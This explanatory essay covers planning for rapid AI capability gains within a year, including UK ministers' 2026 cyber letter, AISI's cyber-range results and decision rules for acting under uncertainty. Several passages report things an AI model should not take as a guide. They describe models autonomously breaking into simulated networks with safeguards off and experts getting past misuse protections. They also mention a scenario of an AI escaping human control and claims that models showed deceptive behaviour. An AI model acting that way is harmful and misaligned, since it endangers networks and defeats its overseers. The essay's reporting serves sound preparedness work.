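# Government preparedness planning for rapid AI capability gains within a year

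## Planning for next year's AI rather than today's

Preparedness planning for AI is the work that governments and companies do now to get ready for AI models that nobody has released yet. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, Britain's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). Most of the letter concerns familiar computer security, but it also recommends that businesses plan for future AI models.

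It was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic had announced the week before. The government's own testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the model substantially better at cyber attack than any they had assessed before. OpenAI had also just expanded its cyber access programme, which the ministers took as a sign that the change went beyond one company. They cited an AISI estimate that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. They wrote that it was therefore vital to be "prepared for frontier AI model capabilities to rapidly increase over the next year" and to plan for that outcome.

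The ministers' claim is less specific than it may look. Kendall and Jarvis gave no probability and did not say how fast "rapidly" is. They named no level of capability, so a board could not learn from the letter what a model of April 2027 might do that Mythos could not. They also set no trigger, meaning an event or test result at which a company should do more or could relax. A reader could extend the four-month doubling to three doublings in a year, an eightfold rise, but the ministers did not make that calculation. AISI's doubling estimates also measure only cyber capability, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* makes clear, while the letter refers to "frontier model capabilities" in general.

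It is also a little unclear whether the ministers were forecasting, since people prepare for events they do not expect, such as fires. But Kendall and Jarvis called the trajectory "clear", which sounds like a prediction.

Their advice had three parts. Boards should discuss cyber risk at their next meeting if they have not done so recently, keep discussing it, and plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident. Companies should put basic protections in place through Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate covering defences against the most common attacks, and ask their suppliers to do the same. They should also follow the guidance of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the message on to operators of essential services, writing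 that frontier models would "continue to advance quickly" and that operators should keep investing in defence.

Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the government recommends these same measures against ordinary cyber threats. The advice accompanying the warning about next year would therefore have been right last year too. This is reasonable because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software and poor passwords. Fixing them is a no-regret measure, meaning it is worth the cost whether or not AI improves. But a company that already holds the certificate and briefs its board learns very little from the advice about what to do differently.

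The NCSC came closer to a real planning instruction in May, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates that would follow as AI exposed large numbers of hidden flaws. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the advice was to automate updates where possible, put internet-facing systems first, and accept that some old technology may no longer be viable.

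### Terms and bodies

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* defines it similarly, as "the most advanced models of AI software". The frontier models of December 2026 are different from those of April, so a plan for frontier AI has to cover whichever models are most capable when the plan is used.

The letter's *planning horizon*, or how far ahead it looks, is twelve months. The NCSC has also published longer-range assessments. In one that looked ahead to 2027, it warned that "technical surprise is likely". A newer one, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, projects the threat to 2028.

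A *planning scenario* is a possible future that an organisation prepares for without claiming that it will happen. A hospital can prepare for a week-long computer outage even if it thinks one is unlikely. The *lead time* of a measure is the time between deciding on it and its taking effect. Most of the case for planning is that lead times can be longer than the warning an organisation gets. If replacing an old server takes six months, and the hospital gets two months' warning of an attack that the server cannot withstand, the hospital is exposed for four months however well it responds.

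Three public bodies come up repeatedly. AISI, a research organisation inside the UK's science department, tests frontier models, often by letting them attack simulated computer networks. It has tracked the models' cyber abilities since 2023. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, defends the UK's networks and turns findings such as AISI's into advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the US federal body that tests frontier models.

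The idea that a government should have plans and drills for AI, as it does for pandemics, is older than the letter. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, published by Wasil, Smith and colleagues in July 2024, examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to fast-moving national security threats from AI. It drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing the form or date of the threat. It considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control after a company hands it much of the company's AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (the files needed to run it), and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, Wasil and colleagues examined how officials would notice the threat, what they could do, and where the gaps lay. Their ten recommendations included regular interviews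 with staff at AI companies, a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside the companies, a dedicated preparedness unit and regular drills. They also wanted written plans for specific scenarios, with "red-lines" or "triggers" to show when a plan should start, and were more specific about triggers than the 2026 letter. They did not argue that their scenarios were probable, but held that plausibility was enough, since scientists might agree on the danger only when an emergency was already close. That is a strong claim, because plausible threats are easy to invent and preparing for each of them costs money.

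### Two hospitals and a patching deadline

Two hypothetical hospitals must each decide how quickly staff have to install security patches, which are updates that fix flaws in software. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so each unpatched machine is easier to attack until staff install the patch.

One hospital sets its patching deadline by what attackers can do now. It chooses 14 days, a limit with official support. Cyber Essentials requires high-risk and critical updates within that time, and since April 2026 a late one has meant automatic failure, as Heaton (2026) explains in *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright*. NHS England's *Respond to an NHS cyber alert* also has organisations acknowledge an alert within 48 hours and complete their response within 14 days. A stricter hospital might follow the NCSC's 2024 guidance, which The Stack's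 *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* summarised as five days for internet-facing systems and a week for operating systems and applications.

In April 2026, the other hospital's managers plan for the attackers they could face in April 2027. They assume, without claiming to know, that by then an AI model will be able to find a way through an unpatched system in hours, and they ask what patching deadline would still protect them. For anything reachable from the internet, it may be a day or less. They then work backwards from that deadline to decide what they have to start this month.

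The reacting hospital has better evidence than the planning hospital because it relies on incidents, alerts and confirmed attacks, all of which have happened. The planning hospital has to rely on trends and laboratory tests, which have gaps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI cautioned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and that its tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A sceptical finance director could fairly ask why a hospital should rebuild its IT department based on that evidence.

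Evidence of harm from AI comes late. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. Experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly found flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, so a hospital waiting for that rise would have had no reason to act. Some people in the health service were already basing their warnings on AI that hospitals had not yet faced. According to *NHS job cuts a risk to cybersecurity*, from the health managers' union MiP, the NHS England board member Mark Bailie told a meeting that models due for release in the coming weeks would "materially increase" the risk of attacks on the NHS.

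The main difference between the two hospitals is timing, which events in 2026 roughly illustrate. Suppose that cutting patching time from fourteen days to under one takes nine months. That figure is invented, but the work would include listing every exposed system, automating updates, replacing machines that cannot take them, and arranging cover at night. The planning hospital starts in mid-April 2026 and finishes in mid-January 2027. The reacting hospital starts when official advice changes, which happened on 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network AISI had built. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called on organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, internet-facing systems now needed patching "within hours (rather than days)",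 and a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Starting on 1 December, the reacting hospital would finish in September 2027.

The reacting hospital therefore finishes the same job seven and a half months later. The delay falls in 2027, when the NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This comparison calls for some caution because it is one case judged in hindsight, and capability happened to arrive early in the planning hospital's window. If progress had stalled over the summer, the reacting hospital would have looked sensible. The NCSC also warned against reading the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

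A hospital that plans ahead is certain to spend money early. It also takes on a risk that the fourteen-day deadline was partly meant to manage, because updates sometimes break things. For that reason, the NCSC's 2024 guidance included advice to test updates on an organisation's own systems and consider rolling them out in phases. In a hospital, a bad update can take down patient records. Patching within hours therefore requires test equipment and fallback systems as well as faster work, and it needs people the NHS is short of. MiP reported a warning from a committee Bailie chairs that internal upheaval was drawing scarce specialists away from critical cyber work.

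The hospital that waits to react keeps that money for patients in the meantime. It may also pay less in the end, because AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, and next year's tools could make fast patching cheaper. But it may pay more if it tries to hire engineers in the same month as every other hospital in the country.

The planning hospital may spend money and disrupt wards to meet a threat that does not come, and its managers would then find it harder to persuade the board next time. The reacting hospital may act too late. In *Board and executive assurance* (2026), NHS England reminded trust boards that the operational effects of a cyber incident often last months or years, so acting late can cost far more than the hospital saved by waiting. Waiting would still be the better choice if the attack were unlikely enough or the early spending large enough, and the letter of April 2026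 contained no figure for either.

A hospital can limit early spending to the areas where the twelve-month scenario would hurt it most. NHS England requires trusts to set and enforce deadlines for fixing flaws, and to allow exceptions only with formal approval, a time limit and some compensating protection. A trust could commit to a one-day deadline for internet-facing servers but keep fourteen days for a scanner that is hard to update, disconnecting that scanner from the internet and ending the exception after six months.

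### Why a year is an awkward span

A government planning for AI a year ahead faces much of the uncertainty of long-term planning and much of the time pressure of short-term planning. If it plans ten years ahead, it has time to legislate but can know little about the models the law will cover. It knows next month's models quite well, but in a month it can do little beyond issuing advice.

A year is long enough for several generations of models. When AISI assessed Mythos in April 2026, its comparison included six other models that had all come out since the previous September (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic; GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI). For the test behind the NCSC's December advice, AISI used three OpenAI models released between July and November. KBY Technologies reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded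 in all twelve. AISI had taken five months to build the test, about as long as the period in which the three models appeared, and the test was already out of date when it was first used.

The ministers' letter appeared eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, but laws take longer. In it, ministers described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a coming protection for hospitals and energy supply. The government had announced that bill in July 2024, and it was still going through Parliament in April 2026. In the autumn 2026 budget, more than six months after the letter, ministers revealed plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Consultation is the stage before anyone drafts a law.

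Budgets and compliance rules mostly run on an annual cycle, which is often a poor fit for a one-year horizon. Heaton notes that Cyber Essentials changes once a year. The 2026 changes arrived in April, the same month as Mythos, so the next regular chance to respond to that model is the 2027 edition. The NHS has a similar calendar. Trusts had to submit their security self-assessments by the end of June 2026, and NHS England planned new policies from September for the next round, on a published schedule that tightens the requirements every year to 2030. The schedule is very useful to hospitals because it lets them budget ahead, but it also fixes the pace of tightening years before anyone knows how fast attackers will improve.

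Political leadership can also change within the planning period. When AISI's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November 2026, the country already had a new prime minister, with more than four months left of the twelve that Kendall and Jarvis had told companies to plan for.

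## Deciding on a forecast that may be wrong

Without a probability, a board reading the ministers' letter could not weigh the danger against the cost of preparing. Most official planning needs such a number. Under the approach called *predict-then-act*, planners rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest ranked. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual sequence, in which analysts use the evidence to make a best estimate of the future, then recommend the action that best suits it. This works when the estimate is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, people argue about the forecast instead of what to do, or choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

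*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments mostly prepare for AI by planning for specific predicted threats. It gives the UK's pandemic planning as a cautionary example. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but they prepared for influenza, and their plans did not anticipate that Covid-19 would spread through people who had no symptoms.

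### A threshold for acting

The reasoning behind predict-then-act fits on one line. An organisation should act now if

p × D × r > C

A defence is worth funding if p × D × r is at least C. Here p is the chance that the capability arrives within the year, D is the damage it would do to an unprepared organisation, and r is the share of that damage the defence would prevent. C is the cost of the defence, minus any part that would be worth paying for anyway. The product p × D × r is the damage the defence prevents on average, so the lowest probability that justifies acting is C / (D × r).

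Suppose a defence costs £10 million and would prevent half of £100 million in damage. (These figures and all the sums below are invented.) The organisation should buy the defence if it puts the chance of the damage above 10 / (100 × 0.5), or 20%. If half the spending would be useful anyway, a wrong forecast would waste only £5 million, and the threshold falls to 10%.

A board can use this rule without agreeing on p. One director may put the chance at 30% and another at 70%, but both estimates are above the 20% threshold, so they can agree to start work. Lempert and colleagues similarly recommend that decision makers ask what they would have to believe to reject one option and choose another.

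The other figures matter just as much. If the defence prevents a quarter of the damage instead of half, the threshold doubles to 0.4. So an error in r can change the decision as easily as an error in p, and r may be harder to estimate because nobody can test a defence against a model that does not exist yet.

Some planners try to do without p. One way is to prepare for the worst case. In this example, that means acting however unlikely the danger is, because a loss of 60 (10 spent and 50 in damage) is better than a loss of 100. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, warns that planning for the worst case is likely to be very costly and may still fail if something unexpected happens.

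Another way is to choose the option with the smaller possible regret. An organisation that acts needlessly regrets losing 10, while one that wrongly fails to act regrets losing 40 (the 50 it could have saved, less the 10 it would have spent), so this method favours acting. But with two options and two possible futures, it always gives the same answer as assuming that p is one half. A planner who leaves p out of the calculation in this way therefore implicitly assumes a rather high value for it.

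### When waiting pays

Most organisations can also wait for better evidence. At p = 0.2, starting now gains nothing on average, because the defence costs as much as it saves. A perfectly reliable test would let the organisation spend the £10 million only when the capability was coming. It would then gain £40 million one time in five, so the test would be worth up to £8 million. At p = 0.9 the same test would be worth only £1 million, since the organisation would almost certainly go ahead anyway. Evidence is therefore worth most when p is near the threshold, provided the results arrive in time to use them.

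An organisation that waits for large studies of an AI model's dangers will always be relying on evidence about an earlier model, because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The results may also be ambiguous, as they were in a large laboratory trial that Anthropic (2026) supported to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was.

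The time a defence takes to build limits how long a planner can wait. The planning hospital needs nine months to speed up its patching. If a reliable sign comes eight months before attackers get the new capability, a hospital that waits for the sign will finish a month late. How much this matters depends on when the attacks come. If they are spread evenly over the following year, the hospital loses about a twelfth of the benefit, and at p = 0.2 waiting is still better than starting now. If attackers concentrate their attacks in the first few weeks, a defence that is a month late may prevent almost nothing, and the hospital has to start before the sign.

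It could instead spend £2 million on the first two months of work, such as listing every exposed system, and keep the other £8 million until the sign appears. The remaining work would take seven months, so an eight-month warning would be long enough. If the sign is perfectly reliable, this staged plan is worth its cost at any p above about 0.05.

Real signs are less reliable. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of cases where the capability is coming and 20% of cases where it is not. The table gives the average gain or loss in millions of pounds, compared with doing nothing.

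| Chance of arrival (p) | Whole project now | First stage now, rest on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −7.5 | −1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +3.4 |
| 0.6 | +20 | +17.5 |

On these figures, the hospital should do nothing if p is below about 0.10 and start the whole project if p is above about 0.43. If p is in between, it should stage the work, committing at first to only the first two months.

### Planning for many futures

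Staging is a small example of *monitor-and-adapt*, which means preparing for many futures and changing course when agreed signs appear. The approach comes from the field of decision making under deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define uncertainty as deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences.

Walker describes a version called Dynamic Adaptive Planning. Planners set their goals, draw up a basic plan and list the ways it could fail. They act at once against the likely failures and hedge against the uncertain ones. They may also try to influence events to make a failure less likely. Then they choose signposts to watch and set a trigger for each. Finally, they prepare the responses before any trigger occurs, doing the studies and engineering design and arranging political and financial support.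 This last step is easy to neglect, but it shortens the lead time, and without it a response may come too late.

Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the American policy research institute RAND, uses computer modelling to look for a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. Lempert and colleagues show how it works using the example of a water company.

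In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, wrote a long-range plan that relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It had not considered climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it look again. The work had four steps:

1. Managers and local people agreed on the agency's goals, the choices open to it and the main uncertainties.
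2. Analysts ran a computer model of the plan in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.
3. They searched the results for what the failures had in common. Three conditions mattered, and only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change hit imported water harder than expected.
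4. They compared alternatives. If the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand, and corrected course when the gap passed a set level, the failures fell to about 30.

The process can then return to the first step with new options. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and water storage, and this plan failed in 25 cases. Adopting every proposed improvement at once would have prevented nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. Most of the gain came from checking and correcting the plan, which didn't require anyone to agree on a rainfall forecast.

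The method can also expose an assumption hidden in a best estimate. In 2007 the US Congress debated and then renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. During the debate, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

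The method is harder to apply to AI. The water agency had a working model of how rain becomes supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how better AI leads to a hospital outage. The counts also look more objective than they are. A plan that fails in 30 of 200 cases does not have a 15% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the cases. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their own set of AI scenarios has this problem, since the choice of scenarios acts as a weighting when nobody assigns weights.

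The timescale differs too. RAND's early book on the method was titled *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, and the water agency planned to check its signposts every five years. A twelve-month AI plan would need checks every month or two to keep up with new models. But a year is short enough for forecasters to use recent trends, so p may be the least uncertain figure in the rule. Monitor-and-adapt is probably more useful for D and r, about which much less is known.

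### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event is observed. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of an AI model that could advise someone without expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

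People can make such a promise without agreeing on p. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who never expects it can both sign, because the sceptic expects to pay for little more than testing. The promise can also speed up preparation before the trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a retrospective by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes an original goal of getting companies to hurry to build the safeguards their own promises required.

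Anthropic's experience shows that thresholds can fail when tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed them. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. The policy partly worked, as Anthropic built better filters for dangerous requests, activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. But the capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high, and Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. This uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking rivals and governments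 to act. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

People can also stop taking a threshold seriously before it is reached. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, written in 2020, to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, and that no pause followed. Nobody actually made that promise, but the example is a fair warning that people get used to things they once thought alarming.

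A trigger can also come too late. The Carnegie Endowment proposes a buffer, so that the "then" begins when tests suggest that the capability is near. But the buffer has to be as long as the safeguard's lead time. If a safeguard takes nine months to build, the trigger has to be set at the level models will reach nine months before the dangerous one. Choosing that level requires a forecast of how fast models will improve, so the commitment still depends on a forecast even though it no longer depends on p.

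### No-regret measures

No-regret measures depend even less on p, because their C is zero and any chance of the feared capability is enough to justify them. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a meeting of about 80 experts and officials in Washington, lists options including independent testing of AI models, planning exercises, better information-sharing with developers and a central office to coordinate across government. Participants thought forecasts of very advanced AI had been unreliable but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthened the case for early planning.

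Disagreement among experts strengthens the case for a cheap first stage, since later evidence may show which experts were right. It does not strengthen the case for the whole project. If half the experts put p at zero and half at 0.2, and a minister gives them equal weight, the minister's p is 0.1, just as it would be if every expert had said 0.1.

People can also easily call a measure "no-regret" because they already wanted it. A coordination office costs money and takes skilled people from other work, so it is no-regret only if it would be useful even if the AI emergency never happened.

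The bigger problem is that these no-regret measures may be too weak for the severe case. If a measure prevents 10% of the damage at no net cost, it is worth having, but 90% of the damage remains. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated mobilising institutions as helpful in many scenarios but almost never decisive. A government that stops at no-regret measures is therefore still betting, perhaps without realising it, that the severe case will not happen.

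### The case against acting early

If an organisation acts as soon as the probability reaches a threshold of 0.2, the capability will fail to arrive four times out of five. The organisation will have decided correctly each time, but it will look foolish, and people may ignore its next warning. The calculation should include this harm. If each false alarm does £5 million of harm to the organisation's credibility, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.27. (A missed danger also hurts credibility, which lowers the threshold.) Planners can reduce the harm by giving the odds beforehand. If the year passes without the capability arriving, a government that said "We think this has a one in four chance and are preparing for it" will lose much less credibility than one whose ministers called the trajectory "clear".

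Early rules can also lock in mistakes. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that many then-current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in a year or two. Planning documents can have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues point to a set of American national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, mostly about terrorism, that kept shaping the government's list of needed capabilities long after the threats had changed.

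Reversible measures reduce the loss if the forecast is wrong. If the organisation in the first example could recover half its £10 million when the capability did not arrive, its threshold would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11. Expiry dates also help, because they make legislators reconsider a measure. The terrorism insurance law came up for renewal in 2007, five years after Congress passed it, which gave legislators an occasion to look at new analysis. But legislators may still renew a bad law out of habit or let a good one lapse. A measure that ends after twelve months is no help if the capability arrives in the fourteenth.

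A promise that is easy to revise is harder to rely on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between late February and early July. This is a sensible pace for correcting errors in a fast-moving field, but outsiders could not count on any one version for long.

Civil libertarians worry most about overreach. A frightened government may take powers it would never get in calm times, and may not give them back. The threshold rule can make this worse, because officials tend to notice the costs that fall on their own budgets. If a restriction costs the government £10 million and costs companies and the public another £20 million, the true threshold is 0.6, but officials who count only the government's share will act at a probability of 0.2.

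Waiting for the emergency does not remove this danger, since governments also overreach when rushed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who believed that the Americans would have taken a very different and much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Legislators who debate emergency powers a year ahead have time to make them narrow and decide who can end them.

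Acting in stages also helps when a forecast may be wrong, because a government can begin with testing and reporting and take stronger powers only if agreed signs appear. It could also adopt a decision rule that Mengesha and colleagues describe as averse to misuse, and hold only powers whose use requires state money and effort but endangers no one else. But such a strict rule might prevent officials from ordering a data centre to stop a dangerous model if a hospital relied on the same data centre.

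## Measured trends: how far capability moves in a year

A planner can start estimating p, the chance that a capability arrives within the year, by looking at how fast AI models have improved. This section starts with AISI's cyber measurements because the ministers relied on them in their letter.

### Task length and doubling times

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length means the time a human expert would need. The tasks test narrow skills, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then ran each AI model on the tasks and estimated the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The time horizon of Anthropic's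 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the curve's *doubling time* was roughly eight months. AISI called this an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. The estimate used a 50% success rate, and by that standard the length of tasks that models could complete had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

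In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The *Trends Report* had estimated a doubling time of eight months from a curve that went back to 2023, so the different starting date may explain part of the change.

The four-month doubling time in the ministers' letter is a little shorter than AISI's February estimate, which ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. But the February data did not include Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than the curve predicted. The four-month figure also has some support from outside cyber security. AISI used results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, or four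 months with Mythos included.

A planner can turn a doubling time into a yearly figure with this formula:

multiplier = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of eight months gives 1.5 doublings in a year, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5). A doubling time of four months gives three doublings, or growth by a factor of 8.

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in task length over 12 months |
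|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, software, without Mythos | 4.2 | 7.2 times |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 4 | 8 times |

At the slowest of these rates, a time horizon of 16 minutes grows to 45 minutes in a year. At the fastest, it grows to just over two hours. After two years, it reaches about two hours at the slowest rate and about 17 hours at the fastest. Choosing the wrong doubling time therefore causes a much smaller error in a one-year plan than in a two-year plan.

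The formula works for task length, which has no upper limit, but not for percentages. AISI reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025, so that rate can double only once more, to 100%.

### Why eight times longer is not eight times worse

Harm often depends on whether a model can finish a whole attack. Suppose breaking into a company would take an expert ten hours. A model whose time horizon grows from one hour to eight has improved eightfold, but it will still often fail to break in alone, though it could be very useful to a human attacker. After one more doubling, to 16 hours, it will usually succeed. Further improvement then adds little to the danger for that company.

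Attackers also do not need a model to succeed 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success and failures had no consequences, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But on a real network a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and AISI's early simulations had no defenders to respond to one.

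Safeguards have also been improving. AISI had experts try to get round the protections against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one. They still succeeded, as they had with every system AISI had tested, so safeguards delay misuse but don't rule it out. Trend data help a planner estimate p in the threshold rule but provide almost no information about D or r.

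### Zero Energy

AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

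AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which is the network behind the NCSC's December advice. The designers planted weaknesses in AISI's earlier ranges for models to find, but planted none in Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for signs of attack.

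OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its own. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

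The second model to solve the range took about 60% less time and cost about 60% less than the first, so capability was still improving after the first success. One range that models either solve or fail does not provide enough data to calculate a doubling time.

AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One Windows password protection was off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks.

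The worst problem was an error in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. A hospital strengthens outer machines like these when it patches internet-facing systems faster. The result is therefore strong evidence of progress since April, but weaker evidence about how well a hospital's outer defences would hold. However, AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

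### A broader index

Governments also need to plan for AI's effects outside cyber security. The research group Epoch AI tracks general progress by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical method from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, so analysts can compare AI models that took different tests. In the standard version of this method, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of passing a given question by the same factor. A steady rise in points can therefore go with exponential growth in task length.

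A board would struggle to plan around a score on this index because the score doesn't correspond to any particular task. The index is more useful for checking whether progress in cyber security is part of a wider rise in AI capability. An apparent acceleration can still depend on which models analysts include. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it repeats the analysis with different sets of models, such as only those that beat every earlier model, or only the main numbered releases from the three largest American developers.

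### AI that speeds up AI research

Fitting one curve to past models assumes the doubling time will stay the same. It could shorten, because AI companies use their own models to develop new ones. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems would do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

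Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main evidence for the estimate was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

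METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers.

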